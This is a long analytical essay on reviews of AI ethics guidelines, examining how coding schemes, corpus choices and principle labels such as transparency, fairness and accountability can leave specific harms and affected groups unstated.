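# What principle labels such as "transparency" and "accountability" leave unsaid about harm in AI ethics, governance and safety literature

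## Labels, harms and how a review counts them

Governments, companies, professional societies and campaign groups publish AI ethics guidelines, which set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Most have no legal force. They tend to be organized around a few broad values, such as transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. So many guidelines now exist that researchers write reviews that count which values recur, and these reviews keep producing much the same short list. Researchers who read the guidelines closely are often less impressed, because people who write "accountability" seldom specify who might be hurt, how it would happen or whose job it is to prevent it. That raises the suspicion that the familiar words hide harms nobody is examining, and a word count can't show whether they do.

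Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 early AI ethics guidelines, 88 percent of which dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18; the other issuers included universities, professional bodies, a federation of unions and a political party. Another wave of guidelines, in education, followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, studied the guidance for schools that 35 US states and Puerto Rico have published since Oregon started in August 2023. Like the early guidelines, this guidance isn't binding, though organisations often comply before they have to, and agencies sometimes turn guidance into rules later.

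Reviewers sort the documents' statements into principles to find out whether the issuers agree. Comparing 84 documents line by line is impractical, so a reviewer groups similar statements into categories and counts the categories. Each category's name is a label. The label "transparency", for example, covers both a promise to publish source code and a promise to explain decisions in plain language.

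### From documents to percentages

A content analysis starts with a corpus, the set of documents a study analyses. No database of AI guidelines existed in 2019, so Jobin and colleagues worked through web pages that listed such documents, ran Google searches from a logged-out browser, and followed citations from one guideline to the next until they found nothing new. They included documents in five European languages and concede that the corpus may lean towards English. A review's findings describe its corpus and apply more widely only by extension. No African or South American country appears in this corpus as an issuer in its own right.

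The next step is the codebook, the rules for which words or passages count under which label. Some researchers fix the labels beforehand. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), a study of instruction files for AI coding agents, started with eight ethics principles and developed finer categories only within them. Jobin and colleagues drew their labels more from the texts they reviewed. Their first pass produced 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. They grouped these into thirteen categories and then eleven, using the ethics literature as a guide. Some of the resulting names, such as beneficence and non-maleficence, are familiar from principlism, an approach best known from medical ethics that works from a short list of general principles.

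The eleven-category scheme groups accountability, legal liability and acting with integrity under "Responsibility", so a company's promise to behave with integrity counts the same as a regulator's statement of who pays damages. A passage about a harm that fits none of the labels goes unrecorded unless the codebook has somewhere to put it. In *TACT* (2026), a method in which three AI models code the same texts, the models must mark a passage that no code fits as "UNCOVERED" and give a reason. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 research papers, and they call their definitions of categories such as "AI safety" and "AI ethics" their main design decision. Different definitions would have put some papers in different categories.

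Coders then go through the corpus and apply the rules. Ideally two of them work separately, so that a reader can tell whether the rules or one person's taste produced the result. The obvious check is how often they agree, but raw agreement flatters them. As McHugh recounts, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out that people who don't know the right answer and simply guess will still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

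$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the coders agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, calculated from how often each coder answers yes and no. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Memon and colleagues had two coders answer 28 yes-or-no questions about each document. They agreed 86.3 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.73. Solving the formula for $p_e$ gives chance agreement of about 49 percent, so the coders achieved roughly three-quarters of the possible improvement over chance.

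Kappa can be misleadingly low when coders give nearly every document the same answer, as they do for the most popular labels. Suppose two coders each find a label in 35 of 36 documents but disagree about which one lacks it. They agree on 34 documents, or 94 percent, yet kappa is slightly below zero. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a methods guide, calls this a prevalence artifact and cautions that it doesn't necessarily mean the coding was poor.

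A high kappa shows only that the coders applied the rules alike. If the rules don't cover victims, even coders who apply them perfectly will report nothing about victims. Rules that do cover victims can be applied consistently. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, annotated papers from two AI ethics conferences with a codebook that covers, among other things, how far the authors address harmed groups and whether they name them. Two people coded 91 percent of the papers, and kappa was between 0.91 and 0.93 on every measure. So, at least for research papers, reviewers can't justify leaving out the question by calling it too subjective to code.

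Most reviews end by reporting coverage, the share of documents in which a label appears at least once. This measure is lenient because it gives a short document as much credit as a long one. Hawaii's school guidance is two pages long and Illinois's is 408, but each counts as one document that addresses algorithmic bias.

### Five invented guidelines

Imagine a corpus of five guidelines and a codebook with four questions about accountability.

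| Guideline | Does the word appear? | Do the authors define it? | Do they name a responsible actor? | Do they name an injured group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | no | no | no |
| D | yes | no | no | no |
| E | no | no | no | no |
| Share | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

A reviewer who reports coverage will correctly write that 80 percent of the guidelines address accountability. Only one of these four guidelines says who would answer for harm, and none describes the harm, but a reader may well take the figure to mean that four of the five issuers have thought about both. Guidelines B, C and D are plain cases of thin treatment because they use a label without saying who may be harmed, what the harm is, how it arises or who must do what. Guideline A covers only the last of these.

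In the state guidance for schools, algorithmic bias appears in 97 percent of the documents and equity of access in 86 percent, but only 42 percent mention rural or underserved communities and 14 percent mention tribal ones. A document can mention a community without saying what could go wrong for it, so even the 14 percent may overstate how many address harms to tribal communities. Oklahoma's guidance assigns the drafting of AI policy to "District Technology Teams" but, as Memon and colleagues note, leaves open which job roles are accountable.

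Still, an omission can have an innocent explanation. The median Native share of enrolment is 10.3 percent in states whose guidance covers tribal communities and 0.4 percent in the others, which may have left the subject out because it hardly arises there. The same explanation doesn't work for rural students, since the states that discuss them are if anything less rural than the rest (a median of 16.6 percent against 28.1 percent, a difference that could be chance). Memon and colleagues also allow that highly prescriptive guidance might overburden school districts or become outdated as the technology changes, so vagueness is sometimes a deliberate and reasonable choice.

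### From a principle to an injury

"AI should be fair" is a principle and doesn't describe an injury to anyone. A harm is an adverse effect that people, or other beings that matter morally, suffer because somebody builds or uses a system. A hazard falls between the two, as a state of the system that could lead to harm.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, use concepts from safety engineering to connect principles to harms. An attribute is an observable property of the system. A criterion is the threshold that separates acceptable values of the attribute from unacceptable ones, and a hazard exists when the attribute's value is unacceptable. If a bank uses a model to decide on loans, the principle is fairness, the attribute is how approvals are distributed across groups of applicants, and the criterion might be equal approval rates. If the rates differ, there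 is a hazard. The harm is what happens to a family that doesn't get a mortgage as a result. An author can write many pages about fairness, metrics and thresholds without discussing that harm.

Rismani and colleagues classify harms using the scheme in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and identified five types. Allocative harms deprive people of resources or opportunities, as when advertisers target housing ads by race and minority home-seekers see fewer places to rent or buy. Representational harms reinforce degrading beliefs about a group. For example, online searches for Black-sounding names brought up a larger share of ads containing the word "arrest" than searches for white-sounding names. Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some people. Speech recognition software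 had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, which leaves Black speakers to repeat themselves or change how they talk.

Interpersonal harms damage relations between people. In one case, a woman's former partner kept turning up where she was, and she learned from the car manufacturer's support line that a second person was using her car's app. Social-system harms occur on a larger scale, often indirectly, as when bots create the illusion of broad consensus and sway votes. The types overlap, and a single system can produce several at once.

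Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy has limits. They drew on English-language literature, most of it academic and Western in outlook, and they expect that some harms have never appeared in scholarship. They also warn that a taxonomy used without reflection can divert attention from harms outside it. A list of harms could therefore have the same defect that critics suspect in a list of principles.

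### Research that nobody carries out

Sociologists call part of what such a list would miss "undone science". Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, use the term for research that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored although social movements or other civil society groups think it worth doing. Typically, a community suspects that something is making it ill and finds that nobody has produced the knowledge it would need to make its case. A neglected harm is a related concept. It is a harm that occurs or is likely but that little or no research examines, whether or not anyone has asked for such research.

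One of their cases, about air pollution, shows how a category can keep a gap in knowledge open. People living beside refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana sampled the air when it seemed worst, using cheap devices called buckets that collect air for a few minutes. The state's standards for toxic chemicals, however, are averages over eight hours or a year. In 2001, activists near the Orion refinery announced that a sample held 29 times the legal limit of benzene. Experts rejected comparisons of this kind, between a few minutes and a long average. They had a point about the arithmetic, but the residents wanted to know whether short peaks make people ill, and standards based on averages gave officials no reason to find out.

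The standards also helped the residents. Because activists had their samples analysed by the same laboratory method that regulators used, a federal laboratory could test the quality of the buckets, and the results had some credibility. In Norco, Shell began its own extensive monitoring programme in 2002, after residents had documented very high concentrations. The programme focused on long-term averages, so it did not resolve the question about peaks.

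People also disagree about what counts as undone science. Some breast cancer activists regard research on environmental causes as the biggest gap, while many supporters of a leading British charity did not think it was their place to tell scientists what to study. Calling research undone partly means taking a side, and the case for doing so has to include evidence about the harm itself.

### Three claims and their tests

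The suspicion about labels combines three claims that need different evidence. The thinness claim is that authors use the labels without specifying victims, injuries, causes or duties. Close reading can test this, as can a codebook with columns like those in the table above. Either test should include related documents, since authors sometimes leave the detail to a statute. The school guidance of 29 jurisdictions, for example, cites FERPA, the federal law on student records. A short paragraph on privacy is more specific than it looks if it points to a detailed law.

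The neglect claim is that some harms go largely unstudied. Gaps in guidelines can't establish this, because a harm missing from every guideline may still have a large research literature. Supporting the claim requires evidence from outside the literature that the harm occurs or is likely, such as incident reports, measurements or testimony. It also requires searching for research without relying on the label, since people in another field may study the same harm under another name.

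The concealment claim, that the labels cause the neglect or hide it, is by far the hardest to support. Thinness and neglect could both be real and share a cause, such as a lack of funding or data, with the labels playing no part. The claim needs evidence that a label misdirects research or makes a gap hard to see. Such evidence would include funders turning down a study because "fairness is covered", or officials discarding data because it doesn't fit the category, as in Louisiana. Labels could also misdirect research in a more ordinary way, through literature searches. Rismani and colleagues built theirs around the eleven principles of Jobin and colleagues, so it was less likely to find a measure of a harm that no principle suggests. They also followed citations and asked experts, which reduces the risk, and their search method doesn't show that any misdirection actually occurred.

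By counting labels, Jobin and colleagues noticed how rarely sustainability and solidarity came up, so in that case the labels made a gap easier to see rather than hiding it. A fair test of whether labels obscure harm has to allow for such results. Silva and Oduro state in advance which findings would contradict their own argument, and the same can be done here. If researchers who start from recorded injuries, without a list of principles, overlook the same people as researchers who start from the labels, then the labels are probably not the reason those people are overlooked.

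## Counting principles in collections of guidelines

Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 guidelines, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (the duty to avoid causing harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence, the duty to do good, appeared in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. None of these eleven principles appeared in every document. Ienca and Vayena later enlarged the corpus to 116 documents for the Council of Europe, and still no principle was common to all of them.

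Smaller collections gave higher figures. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 major guidelines. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) examined 36 prominent documents and sorted their principles into eight themes. The two studies' percentages below are those reported in *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023).

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (21) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) |
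|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 71% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 81% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 81% | 97% |
| Safety or non-maleficence | 71% | 71% | 81% |

Only the last column comes close to unanimity. Corrêa and colleagues' own review is by far the largest, covering 200 documents from 37 countries. They collected 137 descriptions of privacy, or about 69 percent of the documents if each supplied one, and found their combined label for reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness in 78 percent. Transparency, fairness and accountability are the other three principles in their top five.

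Even a single review's figures change as others cite them. Hagendorff's published version covers 22 guidelines, and the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) gives its results as 82 percent for privacy and for fairness, 77 for accountability and 73 for transparency. Corrêa and colleagues give 77 percent for the first three and 68 for transparency. These percentages correspond to 17 and 15 guidelines out of 22, but the preprint reports those counts out of 21, so Corrêa and colleagues probably combined the preprint's counts with the published version's total. A difference of a few points matters little, but the 41-point gap for privacy is large enough to matter, and the codebooks explain part of it.

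### What goes into a label

Jobin and colleagues list the codes behind each label, so a reader can see what they merged. Here is a selection:

| Label | Documents | Some of the codes under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, explicability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | bias, discrimination, equality, inclusion, diversity, accessibility, redress, remedy |
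| Non-maleficence | 60 | harm, safety, security, precaution, prevention |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Solidarity | 6 | solidarity, social security, cohesion |

Under this scheme, a promise to encrypt a database ("security"), a ban on injuring people ("harm") and a commitment to hold back an untested product ("precaution") all count as non-maleficence. A plan to check training data for bias and a right to redress for people a system has already wronged both count as justice and fairness. A company that checks for bias but refuses redress therefore gets the same mark as a company that offers both.

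Merging also affects the totals. If $n(A)$ is the number of documents that contain code $A$, then the number that contain either of two codes is

$$n(A \cup B) = n(A) + n(B) - n(A \cap B)$$

If 40 guidelines mention bias, 25 mention redress and 15 mention both, a label that merges the two codes covers 50. A merged label always covers at least as many guidelines as any code within it. The justice and fairness category contains more than a dozen codes, while trust and dignity have one each, so part of the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking comes from how the reviewers drew the categories. Merging is still better than counting exact words, which would treat "explainability" and "explicability" as different values.

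Hagendorff counts transparency and explainability separately. He marks AI4People, a proposed European framework, as discussing explainability but not transparency. Jobin and colleagues treat "explicability" as transparency, so under their rules the same text would count as discussing transparency.

The most striking discrepancy is in solidarity, which Jobin and colleagues found in 7 percent of their documents. Hagendorff found "solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion" in 10 of 21, or 48 percent. The codebooks must account for at least some of this difference, because 18 of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines are also in Jobin and colleagues' larger corpus (the exceptions are the Beijing principles, the OECD recommendation and an early draft of the IEEE's guidance). Those 18 include eight of the ten that he credits with solidarity, yet Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in only six documents in their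 whole corpus. Hagendorff groups inclusion with solidarity, whereas Jobin and colleagues put it under justice and fairness. There is a similar gap for sustainability, which Jobin and colleagues counted separately and found in 17 percent of documents, while Hagendorff found "common good, sustainability, well-being" in 71 percent.

*Model Cards Revisited* (2025), which covers AI guidelines and the information sheets that developers publish about their models, uses a different division, with only four main principles: reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence. Fairness, privacy and accountability, which lead most other rankings, are not among them.

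### From 56 to 97 percent

The choice of documents probably affects the count for privacy more than the codebook does. Hagendorff applied a stricter rule than most reviewers. He marked an issue only if the guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph, and ignored passing mentions unless the whole document consisted of them. That should have lowered his figures, yet the share of guidelines in which he found privacy is 25 percentage points higher than the share Jobin and colleagues found. He had chosen influential documents that map the whole field, and such documents are likely to have a paragraph on privacy. Fjeld and colleagues also worked with prominent documents.

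Jobin and colleagues included almost anything that an institution had issued as a principle or recommendation, even statements on narrower subjects such as gender inclusion or the future of work. They coded only one part of some long reports. In the British House of Lords report on AI, they coded only the section proposing an AI code, so a discussion of privacy elsewhere in the report would not have counted. They also put data security and data protection law in separate categories outside the eleven principles, and those categories may include some passages that another reviewer would call privacy.

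Counting mentions instead of documents also changes the results. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counts 127 mentions of transparency, 112 of privacy, 98 of accountability and 33 of sustainability in two European texts, the EU's ethics guidelines and its AI Act. It converts these counts into "relative importance" and gives sustainability 5.9 percent. Measured by the share of documents that mention it, sustainability would score at least 50 percent, because it must occur in at least one of the two texts. Neither number measures importance well, because a drafter can repeat a word many times in a definition or settle a question in one sentence.

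The reviews support a weaker claim than "near-universal". In each review, well over two-thirds of the guidelines contain something that the reviewer classifies under fairness or transparency, and more than half contain something about privacy. The 97 percent coverage figure describes 36 prominent documents and can't be generalized to all guidelines. Adding a margin of error wouldn't justify generalizing it either, because nobody has drawn a random sample of AI guidelines, and there is no complete list to sample from.

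The order of the top labels also depends on which kinds of organization wrote the documents. Among the documents that Corrêa and colleagues gathered, government bodies most often call for transparency (89.5 percent of their documents), companies for reliability (87.5 percent), and civil society groups for fairness (88.2 percent). A review that included more documents from civil society groups could have ranked fairness first.

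### Topics near the bottom

Hagendorff also looked for what the guidelines leave out. Only one of the 21, the AI Now Institute's 2018 report, deals with what he calls hidden costs, meaning the labelling of data, clickwork, content moderation, energy and resources. Two discuss the protection of whistleblowers. Only the Montréal Declaration takes up democratic control of AI. He found nothing on machine consciousness, and nothing on the danger that a malevolent artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could threaten human survival. (In 2019 he could still suggest, as an explanation, that real experts considered the idea of strong AI rather absurd.)

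Some of these omissions are more informative about harm than others. Data labelling and content moderation involve identifiable workers, so their near-absence from the guidelines is close to what the critics of labels have in mind. But Hagendorff's single row for hidden costs combines those workers with energy use, so even a higher total would not have shown which of the two the guidelines discussed.

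The finding about AGI also depends on the categories. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, recount that Zeng, Lu and Huangfu included AGI and superintelligence among the ten core terms in their 2018 search of 27 proposals for AI principles. Corrêa and colleagues describe attention to the long-term impacts of AI as alarmingly low, at about 2 percent of documents. But that share includes only the documents devoted mainly to long-term problems. Another 52 percent combine long-term and short-term concerns, a category that can include existential risk as well as autonomous weapons, job losses and environmental damage. The share of guidelines that mention existential risk could therefore lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

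Corrêa and colleagues included some harms that earlier lists lacked. Labour rights and children's rights each have their own label among the 17 principles. A topic got a label only if it had more than ten citations and was distinct enough not to fit under another label, so each of these two appears in more than roughly 5 percent of the 200 documents. Labour rights, sustainability and truthfulness are among the least-mentioned principles. Under this threshold, if eight documents described the same injury to the same group, that injury would get no label, and a reader of the final list could not tell that anyone had raised it.

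Corrêa and colleagues cite several studies of the carbon emissions from training AI models, so the guidelines' writers were ignoring emissions that others had measured. Corrêa and colleagues add that little is known about other environmental damage, such as the depletion of natural resources to build hardware. If that was right in 2023, this other damage is a better candidate for a neglected harm than "sustainability" as a whole, but counting labels would not have distinguished the two.

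### Newer documents

Most of these figures describe guidelines written over a short period. Of the 200 documents Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, with 61 from 2018 alone, well before generative AI became a mass product. Corrêa and colleagues say that generative AI has made truthfulness more urgent and much of the guidelines' discourse outdated. Memon and colleagues' count covers guidance written since ChatGPT, in state documents for schools. Coverage of algorithmic bias in these documents rivals the highest figures in the older reviews, but the documents all come from one country and one sector.

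In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) examine 13 documents from 2018 to 2025, all from bodies that represent many countries, such as the European Union, the OECD and UNESCO. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, without a list fixed in advance, and identified 75 concepts, of which 18 occurred in all six. Six documents is a small sample, and the shared concepts are less than a quarter of the total. Golpayegani and colleagues also warn that terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" often stand for different commitments in different texts.

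They report that accountability, a core principle in the early guidelines from the EU's expert group, is less prevalent in later EU documents, including the AI Act, which instead discuss compliance, enforcement and the AI value chain. The AI Act is binding law and, according to Golpayegani and colleagues, clarifies the responsibilities of the actors along that chain, though they still see gaps in holding data providers and model developers to account. A principle can therefore be named less often even as the duties related to it become more specific, and a count of labels alone could wrongly suggest that the EU had lost interest in who answers for harm.

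By contrast, Golpayegani and colleagues call environmental impact underrepresented across their corpus, especially in recent EU documents. Jobin and colleagues said much the same in 2019, as did the follow-up for the Council of Europe. Reviewers with "sustainability" on their lists have pointed to this gap repeatedly for seven years, and the recent EU texts have not closed it.

### Who writes the guidelines

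Forty percent of the documents Jobin and colleagues collected came from the United States (20) and the United Kingdom (14). Corrêa and colleagues looked for a wider range of viewpoints, but 102 of their 200 documents still came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Seven came from Latin America, one from Africa and one from India.

Language explains some of this. Jobin and colleagues searched in English, German, French, Italian and Greek because they spoke those languages. Corrêa's team, mostly based in Brazil, used English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Neither team could read Chinese, Arabic or Hindi, so both depended on translations. Only 11 of the documents Corrêa's team collected are Chinese, although the team cites a count of 102,161 AI papers published by China in 2019, compared with 74,386 by the United States.

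The count also depends on how reviewers define a guideline. Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states have laws on data protection and privacy, and that researchers have published papers on AI ethics in Africa, but neither the laws nor the papers fit the format they were looking for. Jobin and colleagues excluded legislation and official standards. Such a review would miss a country that went straight to making law, even if its laws specified the victims and the responsible parties more exactly than any corporate statement.

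Changing the topic doesn't necessarily widen the range of issuers. *AI Through Ethical Lenses*, a study of guidelines on AI in healthcare, included eight, two from intergovernmental organisations and the rest from high-income countries. But intergovernmental documents can differ in content. In Golpayegani and colleagues' corpus, sustainable development, climate and peace are notable topics in texts from bodies outside the EU, and 193 countries signed up to UNESCO's recommendation. This is modest evidence that a wider group of authors covers other harms, though these bodies also have broader mandates than the EU's AI regulators.

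Companies and governments each issued 24 percent of the documents Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, but in North America companies issued twice as many as government bodies. Of the 84 guidelines Jobin and colleagues reviewed, 24 were addressed to the issuer's own staff or members rather than the public. Another 13 didn't specify an audience, which is a basic failure to say who must act.

Hagendorff argues that the emphasis on privacy, accountability and fairness reflects a "male" way of thinking about ethics. Women made up 37.1 percent of the named authors in his collection, and 31.3 percent without the three reports from AI Now, an organisation led mainly by women. He argues that these reports, which place AI within a network of social and ecological relationships, come closest to an ethics of care. But because all three come from one institute, the effect of the authors' gender can't be separated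 from that of the institute's mission. His other explanation is simpler and more convincing. He suggests that the most popular principles are the ones for which engineers have developed, or can develop, technical fixes. If he is right, a preference for solvable problems would explain both the short list of labels and the lack of attention to everything else, and the labels would not be the cause of that inattention.

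### Lists made from earlier lists

Reviewers and toolmakers often start from the categories of an earlier review, which could conceal harms. Suppose one team leaves out an injury because it fits none of their labels, a second team adopts the labels, and a third builds a test on them. The omission then looks like a finding, because the three teams seem to have arrived at the same list independently.

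There is good evidence for the copying. Papademas and colleagues compare ten reviews of AI ethics principles. One, by Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, covers 93 articles on the ethical auditing of AI and groups 54 terms into eight principles, which are also the eight most frequent in Jobin and colleagues' ranking. Laine and colleagues then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity to make the list more comprehensive, although none of the articles explicitly mentioned them. With these additions, the list contains the same eleven principles as Jobin and colleagues' list. In another of the ten reviews, Attard-Frost and colleagues examined 47 guidelines using four principles they had chosen beforehand, so the review was very unlikely to produce a fifth.

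Counting across such reviews exaggerates the agreement. Papademas and colleagues find that the principles on which the reviews converge match the seven requirements of the EU's expert group. But Hagendorff's review and the one by Jobin and colleagues both include the expert group's guidelines, so the match partly reflects the guidelines themselves. Papademas and colleagues also left out reviews closely tied to one field, such as education or healthcare, because they wanted principles that apply everywhere. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it excluded the reviews most likely to discuss particular pupils or patients.

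Coders who start with an inherited list can still change it, though. Corrêa and colleagues gave their coders 17 principles drawn from earlier reviews and finished with a different set of 17. The team added children's rights, labour rights, education and truthfulness. Solidarity was on the starting list but not the final one, either because too few documents mentioned it or because the team put the relevant passages under another label. Readers therefore can't tell from the final categories whether solidarity is still as rare as it was in 2019.

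Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, propose automated tests designed to provoke generative AI systems into unethical output. They define ethics as a set of criteria guided by the 17 principles in Corrêa and colleagues' review, which they chose because they consider it comprehensive. Their framework therefore excludes from ethics anything outside the 17, including anything mentioned fewer than eleven times in the reviewed documents, most of which predate the systems under test.

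Yet the list doesn't supply the tests. For the principle of doing no harm, Tan and colleagues take their criteria from a separate taxonomy of harmful online content, which includes doxing (publishing someone's private details), scams, threats of violence and promotion of eating disorders. The principle's label led the researchers to look for these concrete injuries, but the taxonomy limits what their test can detect. Because the taxonomy classifies content, the test can't detect injuries to the people who label the training data, however many prompts a tester runs.

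Tan and colleagues also claim that the focus on fairness has led people to neglect other harms. They point to the large number of papers on fairness testing and to the British government's Data Ethics Framework, which asks for scores on transparency, accountability and fairness but has no separate principle about harm. This shows an imbalance at most. Fairness tests are comparatively easy to write, since a tester can change the gender or race in an input and compare the outputs, and that alone might explain why there are so many of them. None of these studies shows that a label caused the neglect. That would require finding a harm that the original documents describe, tracing how it disappeared when a reviewer merged the categories, and showing that later researchers overlooked it because they relied on the reviewer's list.

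About two-thirds of the tags that Jobin and colleagues attached to their documents were about something other than ethical principles. Their supplementary tables show categories for surveillance, manipulation, deception and malfunction, and one for "vulnerable groups & minorities". They calculated frequencies only for the principles, so their results leave out the passages they had tagged about risks and vulnerable people. Later authors adopted the principles. Tan and colleagues, for instance, summarise the work on guidelines as up to eleven clusters of principles. A count of the remaining tags would show how many of the 84 guidelines mention a vulnerable group at all.

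## What guidelines say under the common labels

Understanding what guideline writers mean by a label requires reading the passages filed under it. Jobin and colleagues did this for all eleven of their principles, and the agreement between guidelines looks much weaker in their reading than in their percentages.

They cite guidelines for most of the meanings they describe. Counting these references gives a rough idea of how common each meaning is. Some references may be only examples, so the counts below are minimums.

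### Transparency

Guideline writers who call for transparency mostly want the organisations that build or use AI to disclose more, but they don't agree on what. Jobin and colleagues cite seven guidelines that call for disclosing a system's limitations, four for its use of data and three for source code. They cite only one each for its possible impact and for who is responsible for it, although someone injured by the system would probably want to know those two things first.

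Writers usually justify transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, though others value it for legal reasons or because it builds trust. But its effect on harm is indirect. Publishing source code prevents an injury only if someone reads the code, finds the fault and has the power to get it fixed. Jobin and colleagues mention an argument that transparency is a condition that helps or hinders the pursuit of ethical principles, rather than a principle itself. If that's right, leaving victims out of a transparency clause is less serious than it looks, provided the document identifies them elsewhere.

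The remedies differ by issuer. Data protection offices and non-profits are the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly suggest technical solutions.

Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions of transparency. ARCC, an ethical framework from Tencent's research institute, includes audits and "individuals' right to know". This right implies that somebody has a duty to explain, but the framework doesn't specify who. The consultancy PwC, in its practical guide to responsible AI, wants people to be able to "look under the hood" and to get explanations tailored to regulators, data scientists, business sponsors and consumers. Corrêa and colleagues find neither a right nor a duty in PwC's version. The list of audiences also omits people who aren't customers, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software, though PwC may have meant the list only as examples.

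### Accountability

Accountability is even vaguer. Many writers use the phrase "responsible AI", but Jobin and colleagues report that they rarely define responsibility or accountability. Guidelines differ on who should answer for an AI system's decisions, with answers including developers (four guidelines cited), designers (two), "institutions" (two) and "industry" (one). If a hospital's software misses a patient's tumour, the patient could complain to the developer, but it's hard to see where they could take a complaint against an industry.

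Some writers propose settling the matter by assigning responsibility and legal liability in advance or in contracts, or by concentrating on remedies for the person harmed. These approaches aren't interchangeable. A contract between the hospital and its supplier can determine which of them pays the other, but the patient isn't a party to it.

Guidelines differ on whether the responsible party has to be human. Jobin and colleagues cite one guideline in favour of holding AI accountable in a human-like way and six that say only humans can be ultimately responsible. Corrêa and colleagues found that most documents make developers responsible for their projects, but that some extend responsibility to users and even to algorithms. Their example of a document that extends it to algorithms is *The Ethics of Code*, from the software company Sage. The Nordic IT company Tieto promises systems that can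 be explained and can explain themselves, which Corrêa and colleagues read as giving the systems some of the responsibility for explaining.

Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FATML), a research community, rejected "the algorithm did it" as an excuse in its principles for accountable algorithms. It addressed the principles to developers and product managers, who are to report, explain or justify algorithmic decisions and mitigate any harm.

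### Fairness

Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines use "justice and fairness" to cover calls to prevent bias and discrimination, respect diversity, and share out access to AI, data and benefits. Public bodies particularly emphasise the labour market. Corrêa and colleagues contrast an Internet Society paper, which connects fairness with socio-economic opportunities for all, with principles from New Zealand that require AI not to cause unjust harm. A company could meet the New Zealand requirement without creating an opportunity for anyone.

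Fifteen guidelines refer to preventing bias and 15 to preventing discrimination, but companies refer to discrimination significantly less often. Discrimination is a harm because it happens to somebody, while bias can be a property of a dataset, which makes it closer to a hazard. Companies may prefer "bias" because engineers can work on it, the reason Hagendorff gave for the popularity of some principles, or because "discrimination" suggests a lawsuit. Jobin and colleagues report the pattern but don't test either explanation.

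Fairness is also the label under which guideline writers most clearly consider people whom a system has already wronged. The references include at least 14 guidelines that call for a way to challenge decisions, or a right to redress or remedy. These are about a fifth of the 68 guidelines under the label, so the label is not always empty.

The two sides of a dispute about facial recognition understood fairness very differently. Researchers had found that the technology had difficulty recognising people of colour, especially Black people, and Microsoft presented its work on the problem as a matter of inclusivity. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, recount two objections. Nabil Hassein, a technologist and organiser, asked whose interests a system that reliably identifies Black people would serve, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson warned against confusing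 inclusion in surveillance with justice. Microsoft was trying to fix a product that worked worse for some customers, while the critics saw danger in one that worked well, because police and others have historically targeted Black communities with surveillance.

The disagreement was part of public debate despite the shared label. Hassein and Nelson raised their objections in 2017 and 2018, while the companies' efforts were still new.

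### Non-maleficence

The label closest to harm ought to be the most informative about it. Many writers under this label, however, just call for safety and security in general or state that AI should never cause foreseeable or unintentional harm. Where they are more specific, Jobin and colleagues report these meanings:

| What "harm" means | Guidelines cited |
|---|---|
| Bodily injury | 8 |
| Discrimination | 7 |
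| Violation of privacy | 7 |
| Psychological or emotional harm | 2 |
| Economic harm | 2 |
| Loss of skills | 1 |
| Loss of trust | 1 |
| Damage to infrastructure | 1 |
| Damage to long-term social well-being | 1 |

Two further entries are "radical individualism" and the risk that technology outpaces regulation, though the second is a condition that makes harm more likely rather than a harm itself. Together the references cover 21 different guidelines, about a third of the 60 under the label. The real share is probably higher because the references may be incomplete, but many writers seem to have promised to avoid harm without saying what kind.

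The harms listed first have not changed much. The executive summary of the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025), a progress report from a coalition for ethical AI, begins with the risks of bias, discrimination and privacy violations. These harms are well documented and deserve to come first in many settings. Existing laws also address them, whereas a worker who gradually loses a skill to automation has no obvious statute to cite.

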